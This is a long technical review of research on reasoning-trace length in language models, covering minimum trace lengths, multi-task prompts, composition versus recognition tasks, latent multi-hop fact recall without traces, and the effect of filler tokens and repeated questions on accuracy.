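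Wu and colleagues attribute the peak in accuracy to a trade-off. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier and less likely to go wrong, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To test this, they trained small networks to add long lists of numbers, with traces that did one or several additions per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with twelve and 68% with one step per addition. When they continued training with rewards for correct answers, the network used the five-step version increasingly often, without any instruction to be brief.

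The best length therefore shows how a model should divide up its work, but the minimum length may be shorter. The best length also suggests that the model did about five additions per step without writing the intermediate sums, so a good trace can combine written and latent reasoning. Nadgir and colleagues derive a similar result from their theory of smaller choices, in which the best trace gets shorter as models become more capable. But they found no clear best length on the hardest AIME problems they tested.

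A trace that is too long can also make answers less consistent. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same model to write traces of different lengths. One version of Qwen3-4B that averaged about 6,600 tokens got 24.7% of AIME questions right, while another that averaged more than 12,000 got 19.5%. They also sampled many answers to each question. Across their models, the most common answer was right more often as traces grew longer, even where the average accuracy of single answers fell. The average fell in those cases because individual answers varied more.

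Comparisons between naturally short and long traces are harder to interpret. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several traces for the same question. Compared with choosing a trace at random, choosing the shortest raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and choosing the longest lowered it. But a trace may be long because the model made a mistake and kept writing to correct it, in which case forcing the model to stop early would not help.

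*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that accuracy among unfinished traces fell after about 2,000 tokens because the traces most likely to be right had already finished, not because further reasoning did harm. The traces that continued from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens gained 8.5 percentage points in accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 points in one with 7 billion. Cutting those traces at 2,000 tokens would have lost correct answers.

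### Ten tasks in one prompt

Models also shorten their reasoning when a prompt contains several tasks, even if nobody sets a limit. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, studied the effect on tasks that models could already do. They gave each model single tasks, kept those it solved in all three attempts, and then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks, unchanged, into one prompt.

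Accuracy fell on six of the eight datasets. The other two consisted of simple factual questions and yes-or-no questions that took little reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it answered ten questions together. Smaller models usually lost more. On most datasets, fewer than 1% of responses reached the model's length limit, so running out of space does not explain the drop.

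To see how much reasoning each task received, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues labelled the tasks and told the models to write the label whenever they turned to a task. They could then count the tokens between labels in the seven open-weight models. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a task receives in a prompt with k tasks, then approximately

T(k) ÷ T(1) = k^m

The exponent m had a median of −0.54. This table shows what the median implies:

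| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning per task, compared with the task alone |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 20% |

Ten tasks together get about as much reasoning as three would get separately. The exponent relating tokens per task to the number of tasks ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, depending on the model and dataset. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open-weight model in the test, the median was −0.15, so each of ten tasks gets about 71% of the tokens it would get alone.

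Models cut long and short traces by about the same proportion, but the tasks with long traces failed most. Two invented tasks show how this can happen with ten tasks in the prompt:

| | Tokens used alone | Minimum needed | Tokens used among ten tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task with slack | 2,000 | 400 | 580 | Still solved |
| Task without much slack | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,740 | Fails |

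The second task fails even though it still gets three times as many tokens as the first, because it needed most of its original trace. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues infer the minimum trace length each task needs from the pattern of failures and did not measure it directly. Tasks with long traces might also be harder in other ways, which would make them more sensitive to any distraction in the prompt.

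A second experiment removed the distraction of other tasks by giving the model one task at a time. The researchers forced it to answer after the number of tokens that task had received in a shared prompt, plus a share of the overhead. Accuracy fell again, and it again fell most on tasks with long traces, so a shortage of tokens alone is enough to cause this pattern.

The forced limit reduced accuracy more than the shared prompt did at a similar number of tokens. A model that shortens its own reasoning can choose a quicker method or skip a check, but a model stopped by an outside limit may be halfway through a calculation. The number of tokens a model needs therefore depends on whether it can plan for the limit, and experiments that cut off an ordinary trace will tend to overestimate the minimum.

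These losses seem to conflict with Srivastava and colleagues' finding that models became slightly more accurate when they answered up to 15 questions at once. Part of the difference is that models have almost no room to improve on tasks they already solve. But with complete datasets and six tasks per prompt, the models tested by Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues lost an average of 10.5 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and gained 2.4 points on the yes-or-no questions. Whether putting several questions in one prompt raises or lowers accuracy seems to depend largely on how much reasoning the questions require.

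The researchers saved tokens without this loss by sorting tasks according to how well accuracy held up in groups. They put robust tasks into large groups and ran fragile ones in small groups or individually. Across seven datasets, this saved 43% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy. On AIME, accuracy fell on nearly every task even in groups of three, so they had to run almost all of them individually.

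Although the paper calls these prompts "compositions", the tasks are independent. No task uses the answer to another, so a wrong answer to one need not affect the next, and the model could do them in any order. The experiment measures how well a model handles a heavier load in one prompt. In a chain of ten hops, by contrast, a mistake at the third hop would normally make every later hop wrong, so giving the third hop less attention would not help the model get the later ones right.

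### How the minimum varies between models

Different models have different minimums for the same problem. Lee, Che and Peng estimated that the minimum on GSM8K averaged 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the two models had similar accuracy (97% and 95%). Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues found that different models often failed on different tasks. The drops in accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.24 between models, compared with 0.81 for the same model at different numbers of tasks.

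Training can change how much accuracy a model loses when its trace is shortened. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B at three stages of its later training. The model shortened its reasoning by similar amounts at every stage, but it lost much less accuracy after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The test problems were the same each time, so training had made the model less dependent on a longer trace.

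These thresholds are good evidence that particular models need some minimum amount of reasoning on particular problems. They do not show that every model would need it. They also do not show that the reasoning must be written as readable steps, because shortening a trace removes computation as well as the written record. Lee, Che and Peng expected a response padded with blank space to work less well than real reasoning of the same length, but none of their 31 prompts tested this.

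## Do token limits hurt composition more than pattern matching?

If traces do the work of composition, a token limit should lower accuracy on problems with several dependent steps and make little difference on problems that a model can solve by recognising something familiar. Minimum trace lengths alone can't confirm this, because a tight limit might lower accuracy on every kind of task. A proper test compares two losses:

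selectivity = (accuracy lost on composition tasks) − (accuracy lost on recognition tasks)

Each loss is the accuracy with a full trace minus the accuracy with a limited one. If composition depends on the trace, the result should be clearly positive.

Few experiments measure everything in this formula. Studies that vary the token limit tend to use only mathematics, and studies that cover many kinds of task usually only turn the trace on or off. Researchers also rarely check whether models solve the "recognition" tasks by recognition.

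### Hard and easy problems for GPT-5.2

Tomlinson and colleagues came close to this design. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance on majority, triplet matching and graph reachability when it could not reason. For contrast, they tested three problems that are easy according to their theory: finding the largest number in a list, finding the last even number in a list, and checking whether two strings of bits are equal.

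GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on the largest-number and equality problems without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, its token use on these two problems levelled off as the inputs grew. On the even-number problem, token use kept rising but stayed far below the level for the hard problems. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of positions in a list, which the theory assumes it can do perfectly.

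The word limits applied only to the hard problems, but a limit could hardly have hurt on problems that GPT-5.2 solved without a reasoning trace. The effect was therefore very selective, but the easy and hard problems do not differ in whether they need composition. In this theory, "easy" means that little information has to reach the answer. For example, one mismatched pair of bits is enough to show that two strings differ. An easy problem can still require more than pattern matching. A model can't recognise the largest number in a new random list from its similarity to other lists. It has to compare the numbers, which attention can do in parallel.

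The hard problems also differ in kind. Graph reachability involves following chains of links, but majority requires only a count. The contrast is good evidence that GPT-5.2 needs a trace when an answer depends on a lot of information at once, but weaker evidence that it needs one to follow chains of links.

### From 2024 benchmarks to newer models

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison across task types, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier. It collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 conference papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. In the collected papers, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it. On MMLU,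 a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model might plan by turning a word problem into equations, and then has to solve them. Traces helped mainly with carrying out the plan, which is the stage where each step uses the previous result. (An ordinary equation solver did this stage better still.)

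MuSiQue was an exception, because traces brought no overall improvement on it even though its questions require several hops between facts. On the SOCRATES questions, which require two hops, a trace helped GPT-4o enormously. The number of hops is therefore a poor predictor of how much a trace will help.

More recent models show a similar ordering with much larger gains. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested Qwen3-32B, which has a setting that turns reasoning off, on 12 tasks in three groups. The averages below come from their results for individual tasks:

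| Group | Tasks | No trace | With trace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit composition | Parity, paths in a graph, best sum from a list | 34% | 91% | 57 |
| Implicit composition | Three mathematics sets, two sets of logic problems | 46% | 86% | 40 |
| Knowledge and semantics | Common sense, exams, reading, graduate science | 73% | 84% | 11 |

In the parity task, the model had to say whether a given digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence of up to 100 digits. In the path task, the links formed either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model had to decide whether a path connected two points. The list task was the dynamic programming problem that Dziri and colleagues used. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B did no better than guessing on any of the three.

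This is the clearest sign of selectivity in any of these studies, although the knowledge tasks left less room for improvement. There were exceptions. The gain was only 10 points on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and similar stories that Xu and colleagues count as implicit composition, but 21 points on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions that they count as knowledge.

### How far ahead a model computes the answer

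A model might still compute the answer to a composition task early and then write steps it doesn't need. To check, Xu and colleagues trained a small add-on network, Tele-Lens, to predict the final answer from the model's internal vector at each token of the trace. If the model had already computed the answer, Tele-Lens should be able to predict it.

On parity, the answer appeared only at the very end:

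| Point in the trace | Qwen3-32B | Smaller model trained on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After counting the second-to-last digit | 51% | 51% |
| After counting the last digit | 94% | 97% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models seem to have kept a running count and determined whether it was even or odd only at the end. On the path task, the answer became readable only after the model had followed a complete path or loop.

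On common-sense and exam questions, by contrast, the add-on could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of finished reasoning.

A late answer does not prove that the model could not compute it sooner. A model that is about to write out its steps does not need to do them in advance, and the add-on may miss information stored in another form. The chance-level scores without a trace are better evidence that the model could not compute the answer earlier. Together, the two results suggest that the model did the computation by writing out the steps on the parity and path tasks.

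Xu and colleagues also used the early predictions to decide when to skip the trace. If the add-on's confidence in an answer passed a set threshold within the first five tokens, they stopped the trace and made the model answer immediately. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its trace on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of exam questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity questions. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

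### Shortening the trace without removing it

The effect is much less selective when the model keeps part of its trace.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared reasoning settings on seven benchmarks, using a score for how much accuracy the extra tokens bring:

score = (percentage points gained by reasoning) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A gain of 10 points for five times as many tokens scores 2. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on three of the benchmarks:

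| Benchmark | Type of task, according to Wani and colleagues | Score at medium effort | Score at highest effort | Accuracy change from medium to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | Sequential | 8.0 | 3.8 | +2.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Sequential | 3.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Recall | 1.3 | 0.3 | +1.5 points |

At medium effort, reasoning tokens raised accuracy about six times as much on AIME as on MMLU-Pro. But reducing effort from highest to medium would lower accuracy by only 2.3 points on AIME and 1.5 on MMLU-Pro, and would slightly improve the programming results. A researcher who compared only these two settings would find almost no difference between tasks in the effect of limiting reasoning, because the medium setting already allows most of the reasoning these problems need.

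Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues varied the type of task and also the length of the trace, since models shortened their reasoning when a prompt contained several tasks. Accuracy held up on simple factual questions, as the composition view predicts. However, with six tasks in a prompt, the seven open-weight models lost an average of about 12 percentage points on GPQA and 6 on MATH-500. If GPQA tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests composition, the composition view predicts a larger loss on MATH-500.

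The size of the cut explains part of the difference. When the models answered one question at a time, they wrote about 6,500 tokens on GPQA and 3,300 on MATH-500. In the shared prompts, they wrote about 67% fewer on GPQA and 42% fewer on MATH-500. The models also already scored very high on MATH-500 when answering one question at a time, so they probably didn't need all those tokens for many of its problems.

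Tasks with long traces also tended to lose the most accuracy within single benchmarks, including MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions. A token limit can therefore hurt accuracy on some questions in a knowledge benchmark and have little effect on some in a mathematics benchmark.

Trace length depends on training as well as on what a task requires. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 got 79% of basic mathematics problems right with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long traces, used about 6,066 tokens and got 72% right. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell to 53%. Such a limit would rarely interrupt the original Phi-4. Both models were given the same problems, so the large loss came from Phi-4-reasoning's longer traces.

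### Finding a rule and applying it

On some tasks, models do better without writing out their reasoning. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a few input-output pairs that followed an unstated rule, and asked for the output for a new input. The nine datasets included grids of symbols, lists of numbers and translations into artificial languages. Average accuracy was about 30% when the models answered directly and 25% when they wrote out their reasoning. The gap grew when the prompt contained more examples.

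Part of the explanation is that a trace separates the examples from the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had the models recite up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from a number as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. They also moved each model's reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the examples, so that the answer again came directly after the examples. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all.

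Distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two of the datasets the models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested separately how well the models worked out the rule from the examples and how well they applied the correct rule when given it. The models were worse at working out the rule. If a model's reasoning starts with the wrong rule, it can then get a question wrong that it would have got right by answering immediately.

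Some correct answers came with a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, which uses a small invented language, the models answered 16.7% of questions correctly when they wrote a trace, but succeeded at both stages on only 5.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were also getting from the examples to the answer without writing the steps, much as they do when answering directly.

These tasks are not a clean test of pattern matching, although the results seem to show that traces hurt it. "Pattern-based" here means a rule connects the inputs to the outputs, and applying it may take several steps. Researchers created two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, to test whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways. The findings fit better with a distinction between finding a procedure and carrying it out. Sprague and colleagues found that traces help with carrying out a plan, and in these tasks the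 main difficulty was finding the rule.

The models in the main comparison were not trained to write long traces, so the results are limited evidence about current models. Zheng and colleagues separately tested some early reasoning models, which used about 40 times as many tokens and did no better than ordinary models that answered directly.

Models may also treat a composition task as a matching task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, taught 12 models invented symbols through examples in the prompt. A star before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash after them meant swapping their order, so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor".

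Adding more examples of each skill on its own usually lowered accuracy on the combined task. The models often matched the question to one of the single-skill examples and applied only that skill. Examples with written steps did not reliably help, because a model could apply a skill at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu, Xu and colleagues showed the models where each skill belonged by rewriting the single-skill examples as two-step solutions with one step marked as missing.

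### Theory of mind and the 1,500-token cap

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The hardest set, HiToM, has questions about beliefs inside other beliefs, up to four levels deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl will look for a pumpkin.

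Capping the trace greatly improved the results for Qwen3-8B on HiToM:

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 55.8% |
| Reasoning, stopped after 1,500 tokens | 70.6% |
| Reasoning without this cap | 48.1% |

OpenAI's o3 also did worse on HiToM with more reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort level to 69.3% at the highest. On the other two benchmarks, which have fewer levels of belief, the effort level made almost no difference. Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning helps in mathematics, where a model can check intermediate results, but hurts in social reasoning, where it may lead the model to abandon a correct first answer.

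If so, HiToM would be a problem for the composition view. Each level of a nested-belief question depends on the one before, so a token cap should have lowered accuracy.

However, many of the failures may simply have been unfinished responses rather than bad reasoning. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. A model that was still reasoning at that point would have returned no answer, whereas the 1,500-token cap forced the model to give one. The wrong answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1, clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. This is about where a 2,048-token limit would fall, since English text usually has four or five characters per token.

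Comparing the capped trace with no reasoning avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B gained 15 percentage points from up to 1,500 tokens of reasoning, as the composition view predicts for nested beliefs. The larger Qwen3-32B also improved even without the extra cap, from 58.6% with no reasoning to 68.0% with reasoning.

Gong and colleagues also found signs of pattern matching in the reasoning traces. HiToM questions come with a long list of answer options, and the models often searched it for one that seemed to fit instead of following the story. When the researchers removed the list, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%. Qwen3-8B without reasoning got slightly worse. Searching the list also uses tokens, so shorter traces could explain some of the improvement.

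### Which labels predict the loss

Removing the chain of thought entirely hurts models far more on exact calculations, long searches and logic puzzles than on questions about facts or common sense. With a looser limit, this difference is much smaller, and the loss depends on how close the model's usual chain of thought is to the minimum length it needs.

The labels "composition" and "knowledge" predict these losses only roughly, because researchers assign them to whole benchmarks. Xu and colleagues classify GPQA as knowledge, and Wani and colleagues classify it as recall, but one of its questions requires at least four reasoning steps. The question gives the energy of an absorption line from a source 2.1 gigaparsecs away and asks what would produce the same line in the Milky Way. A model has to convert the distance into a redshift, use the redshift to correct the energy, identify the result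 as a hydrogen line, and work out which kind of gas absorbs it.

The opposite happens with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to require several implicit steps. The shared prompts did no harm on these questions. To answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model can look up when he lived and when laptops were invented in parallel, then compare the dates, so the question needs few sequential steps.

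Task labels can also change to fit the results. Wani and colleagues first describe IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, as a separate category. After finding that reasoning improved performance on it, they grouped it with the sequential tasks. This makes the link between sequential tasks and the benefits of reasoning look stronger than it would if they had fixed the groups in advance.

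Even a mathematical label can fail to predict the loss in accuracy. Parity is "easy" in the theory that Tomlinson and colleagues use, but without a trace, Qwen3-32B got only 47% of parity questions right, slightly below chance. The theory doesn't account for how hard a piece of information is to compute, and parity is hard for transformers to compute in a single pass. The number of operations that a model must do exactly and in order would probably predict the loss better than any of these labels, but that number is easy to know only for artificial tasks such as parity and the path problem.

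## How many steps current models compose with no trace, and what filler tokens add

Researchers can also control the number of operations by building questions out of well-known facts. They add one lookup, or hop, at a time and test how many a model can do when it has to answer immediately. The best models of late 2025 could often do two hops and sometimes three, and GPT-6 Astra can sometimes do more. Many models also do better when meaningless text comes between the question and the answer, so part of the benefit of a trace may come from extra computation rather than from its content.

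### Two, three and four hops

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a large set of such questions from templates. Each question starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. The next hop uses the number to pick out an element, a US state (by the order in which it joined the union) or the winner of an award in a given year. A further hop might ask for the state's flower or the winner's year of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose place in the order equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) extends Greenblatt's results to open-weight models.

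Greenblatt designed the templates so that guessing rarely works. Each has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The same is true of the intermediate values, so a model gains little by assuming a likely one. The facts in a question are largely unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the combination. He also left out phrases that work almost like names, such as "17th US president", which appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that connecting the two hardly counts as a hop.

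Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Missing facts can therefore explain few of its failures, though weaker models may lack more of the facts. These are some of the results without a trace:

| Model | Text added after the question | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Whatever worked best | 9.7% | 3.9% |
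| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | A count from 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A count from 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. With the added count, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on three hops was 57% of its rate on two. If a fourth hop had reduced the rate by the same proportion, the model would have answered about 19% of four-hop questions correctly, well above chance. Success therefore seems to fall faster as chains get longer, though the longer questions also used a different mix of facts.

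The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the opening of its reply and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its scores.

The choice of facts mattered as well as the number of hops. On a subset of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini answered the Pushkin question correctly but missed a version that replaced Pushkin's age with the atomic number of nickel, even though that version leads to Texas, the 28th state, which is not much more obscure than Nebraska. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which three-hop questions Gemini could answer.

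### Parallel facts and facts in the prompt

Much of the difficulty comes from having to do the lookups in order. In January 2023, Leo Gao proposed two questions to test whether models would be able to compose facts without written steps by 2026. The answer to the first is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Leonhard Euler died, or 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

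The second question is which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Opus 4.5 got this wrong every time. Gemini 3 Pro was right 20% of the time without filler tokens and 80% with them.

Greenblatt found the same difference on larger sets of both kinds of question. Opus had five copies of each question to read, and Gemini had filler:

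| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What is the sum of these two facts? | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Which element has that sum as its atomic number? | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The models could recall two facts in parallel and add them, but they often failed when they had to use the sum for one more lookup, even though that lookup is easy on its own.

Models also did better at adding several facts than at following the same number of hops, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, and the median total was 288. Its answers tended to be too low, possibly because it sometimes left a fact out.

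Hops are much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, and repeated the tables and the question. Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It didn't have to recall any facts, only match an entry in one table to an entry in the next.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) made a similar comparison with newer open-weight models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning turned off. When the models had to recall the facts, they got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they had memorized every fact. In another version, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains of the same form. All three models then got at least 94% right on questions with up to three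 hops. At six hops, Kimi fell to 29% and the others to chance.

When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, accuracy on six-hop questions was 36% to 71%, far higher than with either the prompt or memory alone. The prompt and memory may support each other, or familiar names may make the right chain easier to guess.

These results fit the earlier point that a network can do many lookups at once if every intermediate item is already in the text. However, having the facts in the prompt is not always enough. The same three models correctly named a direct neighbour in a graph 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

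Latent composition from memory also seems to require very large training runs. In *Physics of Language Models*, the models that reached only about 50% on two-hop questions scored at least 99.1% on the single-hop version. According to the paper, latent three-hop reasoning would probably need even larger runs.

### GPT-6 Astra and the airport question

GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains from memory. In September 2026, Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model, and neither model used any reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

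The most informative prompts are four versions of the same question. The shortest starts from Belgrade's international airport, which bears an inventor's name. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The other versions describe Belgrade indirectly, and each adds one more hop:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Hops | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
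|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| As above, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance with 50 samples, but the other two drops are too large for that. Astra probably knew Einstein's birthplace, which is a well-known fact, so the extra hop itself seems to have caused the last drop. But hops are not equal units, since finding the farthest-downstream capital means comparing several cities, which may take more than one operation.

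Extra hops do not always lower accuracy. Subramani also asked a longer version of the physicist question described earlier, which described sake as the national alcoholic drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra again answered correctly in all 20 attempts. The clues in the longer version overlap, though, so a model might identify the grain from all of them together without first working out the country and then the drink.

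Neither model ever solved a cipher in which two letters stand for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. "oy" means T, because O is the 15th letter, Y the 25th and T the 20th. The prompt gave one coded phrase and its meaning, "Think step by step". From this, the models had to work out the rule and use it to decode a message of 27 letters. Each letter takes only a short calculation once the rule is known, so the difficulty may have been in finding the rule.

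Subramani calls the study unsystematic and its tasks unrealistic. It covers only two models and has no error bars. He also published his favourite examples, including the airport questions, separately from the full results. He thinks Astra may have answered some questions without doing every step, but probably not most of them. He roughly estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. He considers looping a likely explanation for the difference. He thinks people who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the factual questions Astra struggled with.

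### Longer calculations

Astra's lead also appears on calculations that require no knowledge. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, tested OpenAI models on a benchmark called LatentMathBench. A typical problem gives starting values for four variables and then changes them line by line:

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | a = 8, b = 9, c = 2, d = 3 |
| b = b − d | b is 6 |
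| d = a + 1 | d is 9 |
| b = b − c | b is 4 |
| c = d − b | c is 5 |

The model gets only the lines, not their results, and must immediately output the final value of one variable. Baert measured the problem length at which each model succeeded half the time. Without using reasoning tokens, Astra reached a length about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

The number of lines overstates the number of steps. In the example problem that Baert published, only 11 of the 20 lines affect the answer, because later lines overwrite the results of the others. The longest chain among those 11 has eight operations. Baert noticed that Astra could predict some answers statistically without doing all the steps, so he made new versions to remove the most obvious shortcuts. These used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on them, but Astra could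 still handle problems about three times as long as the others.

Astra handled far more steps on LatentMathBench than in the airport question. A reader of Baert's post suggested that the order of the text explains this. LatentMathBench gives the first operation first, so a model can start calculating while it reads. In the longest airport question, the first fact to look up, Einstein's birthplace, comes at the end, so the model has to do every hop after reading the last few words.

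As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Baert also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's systems blocked the requests as apparent violations of its rules against reverse engineering.

### What filler tokens can do in theory

In Greenblatt's experiments, adding a count from 1 to 300 nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions, even though the count contains no information about the question. Researchers use such filler to separate a trace's role as a record from its role as extra computation.

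Filler tokens let an ordinary transformer do more computation in parallel, because each one passes through all the layers and can hold its own intermediate results. But unlike a written step, a filler token does not carry results from a high layer back to a low one, so it does not increase the number of operations the model can do in sequence.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a small network can learn to use this extra room. Their main task was 3SUM, in which the network decides whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because their first digits and their second digits each add up to 10, which counts as zero.

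With a row of dots before the answer, the network can use each dot to add one pair of items. At one dot, it might add 10 and 73 to get 83. The next layer checks whether the list contains 27, the item that would complete the triple. The calculation at one dot doesn't depend on the result at another, so the network can check all the pairs at the same time. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, which is a lot of work to fit into the position where the model writes its answer.

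A network with 34 million parameters and four layers reached 100% accuracy on this task with filler dots. Without them, it fell further behind as the lists grew to 12 items, even with five times as much training. But it learned to use the dots only when the training data also included written solutions that listed the sums of the pairs. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results.

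Filler cannot replace written steps on every problem. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer stays within TC0 even with polynomially many dots, because the dots make the circuit larger but not deeper. A written trace of polynomial length would let it solve every problem in P. If the usual conjectures are right, no polynomial number of dots would let a transformer track the shuffled cups for every number of shuffles.

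### Filler and repeated questions in current models

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than without them, and Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit. Later models benefited without special training. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model in which Greenblatt could measure a gain.

He studied the effect most closely on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer them without a trace:

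| What the prompt added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% |
| A count from 1 to 300 | 51.1% |
| The same count, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| A false statement that filler would follow, but no filler | 45.8% |
| Repeated ellipses | 50% |
| 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text | 51% |
| More copies of the problem | 51% |

The false statement barely helped, and describing the count as a distraction did no harm. The gain must therefore come from the tokens themselves rather than from the prompt's wording. More filler generally helped up to a point, but very long filler often lowered accuracy.

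Repeating the question works about as well as filler for the strongest models and usually better for weaker ones. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a model processes the start of a question without access to the end. In a second copy, every token can attend to the whole first copy. Repeats may therefore help for reasons unrelated to the extra computation that added tokens allow. With no worked examples in the prompt, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%.

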